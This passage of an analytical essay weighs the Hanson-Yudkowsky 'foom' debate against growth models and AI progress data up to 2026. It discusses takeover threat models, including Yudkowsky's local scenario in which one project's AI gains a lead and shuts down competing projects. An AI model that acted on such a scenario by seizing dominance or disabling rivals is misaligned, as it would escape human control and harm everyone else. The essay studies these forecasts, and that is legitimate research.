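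This history is plausible, but Hanson notes that many things changed at once in each transition, and picking out the main one is a matter of judgement. The pattern also leaves open how widely discoveries have to be shared. For example, a thousand copies of an AI inside one company could share discoveries perfectly with each other and with nobody else.

### The growth modes in numbers

Hanson took the numbers for the prior from his paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000. In it, he fitted three periods of exponential growth to estimates of world output over two million years, mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long. For comparison, he added an earlier period in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years.

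| Growth mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed relative to previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million B.C. | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 B.C. | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 144 times |

The last column shows how many times faster each mode doubled than the one before it. If the next mode sped up growth by a similar factor, between 144 and 246, the world economy's doubling time would fall from 6.3 years, or 329 weeks, to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The abstract of a later version of the paper suggests a doubling time of days.

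The 6.3 years may look wrong, since the world economy was doubling about every fifteen years when Hanson wrote. He explains the difference by a slow transition. If x is what the old mode contributes and y what the new one contributes, he combines them as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is a plain sum. When a is large, C follows whichever term is bigger, so the new mode takes over abruptly. The fit gives a = 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, but only 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming. On these figures, industry's contribution overtakes the older one only in 2020. Starting from the observed doubling time of fifteen years, the next would be three to five weeks.

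Hanson also fitted the model to data that stopped in 1900, to see how well it would have forecast the next century. It predicted a 22-fold increase in output, but the actual increase was 37-fold. The estimated doubling time for industry barely changed, but the date of the transition shifted from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than timing.

### Fast growth is not a takeover

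A world economy that doubled every two weeks would be astonishing, but if every company doubled along with it, nobody's share would change. An invented example, which neither man used, shows what else a foom requires. Suppose a project starts with a millionth of the capacity of the rest of the world and has to match it in four weeks. It must outgrow the rest by a factor of a million, which takes about twenty doublings. Its size relative to the rest must therefore double every

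28 days / log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 28 / 19.9 ≈ 1.4 days

If the rest of the world is doubling every two weeks, it grows fourfold in that time, so the project has to grow four-millionfold. A foom that took two years, which Yudkowsky also accepted, would need a relative doubling about every 37 days. That is far less extreme, but the project would still have to outgrow everyone else at that rate for two years.

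Hanson explained his objection in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* that now appears in the collection *Our Future*. He asked what would let one small project innovate so much faster than all the others, which are also trying as hard as they can. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and might have imagined a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square.

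Hanson expects machine minds to bring another jump in growth, so the rarity of such jumps, one part of his prior, is weak evidence against a foom. His claim that gains have spread more equally with each jump is more relevant, but that trend has only three data points.

### Three events or one long acceleration?

Three cases would be few even if everyone agreed on how to count them. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, reads the same history as one process that keeps speeding up, with random shocks along the way. David Roodman, then an economist at the foundation Open Philanthropy, assumes that the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, y:

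growth rate = s · y^B

Growth is exponential if B is zero, and each doubling takes less time than the last if B is positive. Roodman's preferred estimate, from data going back to 10,000 B.C., is B = 0.55. Without the shocks and a small adjustment for depreciation, each doubling would then take about 68% as long as the one before, and an infinite number of doublings would fit into roughly three times the length of the first. The median year in which the fitted model reaches infinity is 2047. Although Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, he concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries suggest, and that it could speed up enormously or collapse.

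On this reading, farming and industry are small variations on a single growth curve, not separate events that could supply a base rate. But the curve fits badly in places. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was increasingly high compared with the model's predictions, and since 1960 growth has fallen increasingly short of them. In a comment under Ben Garfinkel's review of this research, Roodman accepted that the accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", which is closer to Hanson's view. He added that Hanson's pattern, if it continued, would also lead to a singularity, because a mode that doubles output every few days could give way to an even faster one almost immediately.

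Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) finds very little support for the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. A single jump in growth around the industrial revolution fits the data at least as well, and most of the early data are extremely unreliable. One well-known series for the period from 10,000 to 400 B.C. seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

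Poor data are also a problem for Hanson, who calls the evidence on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*. In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that three separate exponentials need more adjustable numbers than one accelerating curve and still fit the period after 1500 terribly. He suspected that people take the three-exponential model seriously mainly because of a popular sense that the revolutions were sudden. Hanson compared the two models in his paper and found an average error of 1.7% for his three modes and 10% for a simple accelerating curve, but some of that advantage comes from the extra adjustable numbers.

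Recent growth also appears slower than Hanson's fit implies. By his figures, world output should have doubled about every thirteen years between 2000 and 2020, as industry finished taking over. By Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took nineteen years.

I put little weight on either model's precise forecasts. It matters more for the foom debate that both describe world totals, which don't show who owns the output. If Roodman is right, Hanson can no longer rely on his count of rare events, but Yudkowsky still has to explain why one project would get ahead of everyone else.

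### The exception in Hanson's argument

Hanson's conclusion holds "unless" established ideas about growth give a reason to treat AI self-redesign as special. Much of his argument depends on whether this exception applies, but in the 2013 post he recommends the economic literature without going through it to check.

Roodman's account of growth theory suggests that AI could be a large exception. Standard models produce steady growth because they assume that something, such as the number of workers, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. If every input instead comes from reinvested output, steady growth almost never occurs. Machines that could do the work of researchers would make labour such an input. So even the vetted concepts give some reason to expect AI to change the world's growth rate.

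In a 2019 post in *Our Future*, Hanson also points to economists' work on why firms make some things themselves and buy others, which bears on whether one project would keep the gains. Making something in-house tends to pay when it needs close coordination with the firm's main decisions and is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. This theory gives Hanson a better argument against a local foom than the rarity of growth jumps does, though economists developed it for firms made of people.

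Yudkowsky's main reply, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a technical report for MIRI, repeats his point that science has never rewired the brain. Economists have therefore never observed growth in which the design of the minds producing it could change, as he expects it to with AI.

He supports this with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to fall when inflation rose, but this was while the US central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank abandoned that policy to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect continuing inflation, and the relationship shifted. Lucas concluded that a forecaster needs to model the causes of a pattern, because the pattern may not hold if those causes change.

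Yudkowsky applies the point to computer chips. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every eighteen months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, the second doubling would take nine months, the third four and a half, and so on. All the doublings together would take

18 + 9 + 4.5 + … = 36 months

He doesn't expect this to happen, partly because chips also face physical limits. But he thinks it would be strange to expect engineers who think a million times faster to still take exactly the old eighteen months.

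His example of a pattern that could mislead an observer is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its output doubled every two minutes, slowly enough to control, because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this because he understood how the atoms behaved, and he could not have learned it by extending the graph of past output.

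Fermi, however, had a tested theory of neutrons. Yudkowsky admits that nobody understands minds nearly as well, and that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. This is roughly why Hanson wants vetted concepts. His standard, which is to use categories that have already helped people explain similar things, also partly answers the complaint about tennis, because it gives a way to choose between comparisons. But the two men can still apply it differently. Hanson values farming as a jump in economic growth, while Yudkowsky, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), values it for leading to trade, debt records and eventually writing, which let human thought accumulate.

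One retort to Yudkowsky is that he is playing reference class tennis too. By insisting on working through the details of AI, he puts it in the class of things that people predict best that way, and that class also has a poor record, as Kahneman's textbook project showed. Yudkowsky accepts comparisons with past cases for things like this year's Christmas shopping, but he expects them to fail when the new case differs from the old ones more than the old ones differ from each other. He also says he has some idea how to look for evidence when two people disagree about causes, but doesn't know what to do when they simply choose different comparisons. I think he is right that AI could fall outside the range of past cases, which is a reason to be less confident in Hanson's prior but isn't evidence for a foom.

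Yudkowsky objected more specifically that Hanson's picture of the future, an economy of copied human minds, leaves out faster, larger and better-designed minds, which he thought would matter more than additional minds. In response to a draft, Hanson said that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean he considers it negligible. Yudkowsky agreed in general but thought that in this case the omission made the forecast predictably too low.

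### Who can copy the leader?

Humans are the difficult case in Hanson's list because they did displace their rivals. He attributes this to chimps' inability to copy them. Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation: improvements in human ancestors' brains never entered the chimpanzee gene pool, so our ancestors' lead kept growing. He contrasts this with China, whose economy was growing at about 8% a year while Australia's grew at 3%, because China could cheaply import knowledge others had produced.

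The two men largely agree about when gains stay local, but they disagree about whether AI projects will resemble countries or species. If rival teams can copy a discovery within days, the cause of Hanson's trend towards more equal gains should continue. Otherwise, we can infer little about AI from the trend through farming and industry.

Yudkowsky's report describes the two extremes. In the most local version, only a few projects lead, they publish little, and their designs differ so much that one AI can't use another's improvements. One project finds an algorithm that starts a self-sustaining rise in its AI's abilities. Even a seven-day lead could then be decisive if those abilities jumped at the end and the AI could shut down its competitors before they reached the same point. In the most global version, many similar AIs trade improvements, and an inventor earns more by selling a discovery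 than by keeping it. Most of each AI's improvements come from outside it, and those that fall behind catch up cheaply.

Yudkowsky expected something closer to the local version, mainly because he expected very large returns from improving a mind. He gives an extreme example, which he doesn't consider plausible, in which one simple trick leads to superintelligence in five seconds. The runner-up would almost certainly not find the trick in the same five seconds, however open the field was. Large enough returns could therefore produce a single winner under nearly any other conditions. The argument is valid, but it depends on the size of the returns, which nobody had measured.

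He also notes that humans might not share in the gains from a global explosion, even if those gains were spread more equally among AI projects. AIs might pass improvements to each other, but a new way of thinking can't easily be installed in a human brain.

Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards Hanson on locality. Chess programs had improved faster once programmers began publishing their code. Yudkowsky wrote that this evidence and Hanson's argument that AI designs would become more alike had shifted him "significantly" towards thinking that a world of many competing AIs was "not completely unthinkable".

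## How the points of disagreement have fared since

Hanson kept disputing foom after 2013, but he came to rely less on insights being small and more on the difficulty of one project keeping a big insight to itself. In his 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Overcoming Bias, he doubted that a small project could out-innovate the rest of the world, because he saw intelligence as the average ability to do many mental tasks. Brains and computers do these tasks by combining modules, and a system that did well at most of them would probably need thousands of good modules, far more than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons could produce alone. A project that hid its improvements would also lose the money it could earn by selling them. He thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries".

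The success of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT prompted Hanson to restate his position again on Overcoming Bias in March 2023. He now expected the world economy to go through a transition of about a decade, some time in the next few centuries, and then to double every few months or faster. In 2008 he had estimated a doubling every week to month. He also added conditions for a foom. The project would have to stop others from using its key innovation while it grew and manage its own enormous problems of internal coordination. Its AI would have to be an agent with its own plans and goals.

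In the same post he granted that, in a sense, humans, farming and industry each probably came from a single underlying innovation. But he wrote that these were the three biggest innovations in history, and that each time large parts of the world grew together. This concession shifts the argument from the size of insights towards how fast they spread.

Hanson thought chatbots were especially unlike the self-improving agents people feared. He soon added that even a text predictor with human-level abilities could not foom unless it was also very good at designing and testing new AI architectures. AI companies now use their models for part of that work. By autumn 2026, Hanson was writing mostly about how cultures change, with occasional posts on AI such as September's *Don't Other AIs* (Hanson 2026).

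### Have the insights been chunky?

The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is probably the closest thing AI has had to the kind of insight Yudkowsky expected. It compares all the words in a text with each other at once and learns which ones matter to which, whereas older recurrent networks read one word at a time. The researchers built it for translation, but it soon worked for other language tasks, images and speech. Its main component, attention, already existed, so the veterans Hanson cited in 2011 could still call the transformer a rearrangement of old parts.

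In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to measure how much such changes contributed. Earlier research had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested important innovations on small models and added results from the literature, but could explain less than a hundredfold gain. They then compared recurrent networks with transformers at different sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Counting this effect, they could explain a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers.

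On these figures, one change did more than all the small ones together, which favours Yudkowsky. But most of the gain appears only on very large computers, so a team that discovered the transformer in a basement would have gained little from it.

Another candidate is the use of reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach language models to reason at length before they answer, which developers have done since 2024. Tillman (2026) thinks this way of spending more computing power on each answer has probably sped up general AI progress. On the other side, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to many small things.

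Both large changes, the transformer and long reasoning, spread beyond the companies that developed them. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. OpenAI released its first long-reasoning model in September 2024. About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model that anyone could download.

### Architecture, content or computing power?

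In 2008 Hanson expected serious AI projects to import the knowledge in Cyc, Lenat's hand-built database, if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat believed. Cyc grew to about 25 million axioms by its company's count and still had customers in 2023, but Yudkowsky was right about it, since the leading language models learned about the world from ordinary text without it. Their training still partly supports Lenat's view of how much knowledge matters, because developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

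Yudkowsky has fared worse on computing power. He had guessed that a mind about as clever as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. The current AI boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition program. Its makers took a decades-old method, neural networks, and ran a much bigger network on graphics chips. Hanson had described almost exactly this pattern in 2011, in which progress comes when hardware is cheap enough to use old methods more vigorously.

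Algorithms have mattered too. According to the forum post *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, the computing power used in training has grown about fivefold a year and the efficiency of the algorithms about threefold. Together these multiply effective computing power by fifteen each year. On a logarithmic scale, hardware supplies

ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59

or roughly three-fifths of the growth. The division isn't clean, because researchers need computing power to discover better algorithms, and the biggest algorithmic gain depended on scale.

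In 2023 a reader of the ebook collected the predictions that events had tested. For each one, the reader asked whether the outcome would have been a bigger surprise to someone who had believed Hanson or to someone who had believed Yudkowsky. By this test, Yudkowsky did better on Cyc and on whether AI would come before brain emulations, while Hanson did better on computing power and on whether AI projects could share improvements. The reader put Hanson slightly ahead overall.

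Others disputed the scoring. One critic argued that people in 2008 would have got further with today's research papers than with today's chips. Another thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning should not work at all, because he expected intelligence to need a lot of separate engineering for separate skills. The second objection has some force, because Hanson's thousands of modules are hard to find in a language model. Developers train such a model mainly to predict text, and it can then write code, translate and answer questions about law. Yudkowsky later said he had argued for this kind of generality during the debate, but the reader searched the ebook for the argument he described and did not find it.

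The two men had already disagreed about content in 2017. That year Google's AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which became better than any human at the board game Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. He thought Hanson was relying on that kind of accumulated knowledge to prevent rapid gains. Hanson considered it very weak evidence, since his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content.

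Hanson's reply was fair at the time. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can produce all the experience it needs. DeepMind's later program for StarCraft, a video game with hidden information, had to start by learning from human games. Mathematics is a harder case for him. A commenter on his 2011 post had asked how surprised he would be by automatic mathematicians that beat humans. In 2026 OpenAI reported progress on long-unsolved problems in fields such as geometry, cryptography and complexity theory, which studies how hard problems are for computers.

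These results seem to have come from a mixture of all three ingredients. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers. A model can then learn from its own attempts, as AlphaGo Zero did, but it begins with a vast stock of human writing and uses enormous computing power. The results should greatly surprise anyone who thought in 2014 that software needed centuries to rival people, but that doesn't mean one master trick produced them.

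### How quickly do rivals catch up?

AI designs have converged, much as Hanson predicted. Most leading systems now use some version of the transformer, so a better training method developed at one company will often work at another. But developers usually train each new model largely from scratch, and they can't simply copy what one model knows into another with a different design.

One way to measure the leaders' advantage is to compare the models they sell with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long before each open model's release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Several major open models were two to six months behind at release. On 3 December 2026 the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had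 reached 93 days earlier.

Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at cybersecurity. Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) found that if the trend on one popular index continued, the gap would close on 3 December 2026, the day of Raschka's measurement. Dborin did not trust this forecast, because the average gap over eighteen benchmarks had stayed just under five months for the whole period. Raschka used a different index but still found a three-month gap, which suggests that Dborin was right to be sceptical.

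These gaps are far shorter than the period when only the United States had nuclear weapons, and they support Hanson's expectation that others catch up. But they don't account for models that companies have not released. In the autumn of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's research and saw data on some of its unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic, at least, therefore believes it has secrets that would be useful to its competitors.

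Rivals might also steal a leading project's models and research secrets. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano thinks AI companies should pause progress on algorithms until they can secure both, because otherwise China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Few people would welcome such theft, but it would spread the gains and make it harder for one project to get far ahead of the others.

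### Does AI help its own builder most?

The feedback that Yudkowsky predicted has begun. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI described in September how it uses AI to speed up its own research. At the same time, its chief scientist warned that faster progress was creating new dangers, and called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

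METR tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America reports that this length doubled every four months in METR's original data. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Judgement lags behind these abilities. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

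METR's study of Anthropic is the most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up a company. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. The speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. When METR included models from other developers, its estimate fell to 1.4 times.

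The last figure could mean that Anthropic is pulling away, but METR offers two other explanations, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. AI companies also sell their models to the public, so rival researchers get much of the same help a little later.

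Whether the feedback will keep accelerating depends on how fast improvements get harder to find. Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far makes AI software r times two-fold better, so that software quality S grows with total research R as

S = R^r

If AIs do all the research, and better software means proportionally more research on the same chips, then

dR/dt = R^r

This is a case of Yudkowsky's equation from 2008. Each doubling of R takes less time than the one before if r is above 1 (about 87% as long at r = 1.2) and more time if r is below 1. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded from past efficiency gains that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The equation assumes that more AI researchers are enough to produce more research, but a shortage of chips for experiments could still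 slow the feedback.

Economists and forecasters disagree about the pace. Anton Korinek, an economist who now leads research at Anthropic, warned that full automation of AI research could cause a growth explosion within three years (reported in Cole, *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, 2026). Charles Jones expects AI to keep improving very fast but to add only modestly to economic growth in the medium term (reported in Conversable Economist, *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least*, 2026). Ege Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo put it above 50% (Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026).

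Hanson could accept even Kokotajlo's figure, since he objects to "local" and not to "fast". Yet the two are connected, because a lead that stays the same in months becomes larger in ability when progress speeds up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months and that the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months. The leaders can therefore handle tasks

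2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. If the doubling time fell to one week and the followers stayed 4.4 months behind, the ratio would be about 2^19, or half a million. Task length would no longer mean much at that point, but the leader would plainly have an enormous advantage without having lengthened its lead by a day.

To prevent this, the followers would have to catch up faster as progress sped up. They may be doing so thus far, since Mozilla finds that the length of tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months. But during the period Mozilla measured, leading companies sold their best models fairly soon after building them. A company that kept its models for its own research would give its rivals much less to learn from.

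### The size of the first project

Hanson's doubts about small teams look justified, since the leading AI projects are now large operations rather than a brain in a box in a basement. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year in August 2026. Yudkowsky did not rule out that a large organization with huge amounts of hardware would build the first advanced AI, but he thought it less likely because he expected algorithms to matter most.

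The same growth makes it easier for one company to become dominant. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so Anthropic's revenue equals about one part in 1,800 of it. Revenue is a crude measure of a project's capacity, but a project with that share needs about eleven doublings relative to the rest of the world to match it, while one that starts with a millionth needs twenty. To do it in two years, the larger project would have to double its relative size every 67 days. According to *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Anthropic tripled its revenue in one quarter of 2026, which means doubling about every 58 days. Hardly anyone would expect a company to keep that up for two years, and much of the money goes to the firms that supply its chips and data centres. Still, one company has now grown for at least three months at a rate that seemed absurd for a single project in 2011.

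A takeover by a company this large might not count as a foom, because the company would not have started small. But a rich company with a short lead could still prove the weaker Jane Street motion about first movers right, without outgrowing everyone else combined. So far, though, being first has not secured any company's position. OpenAI started the chatbot boom in 2022, but by Raschka's measure Anthropic had the best public model four years later, with freely downloadable Chinese models about three months behind.
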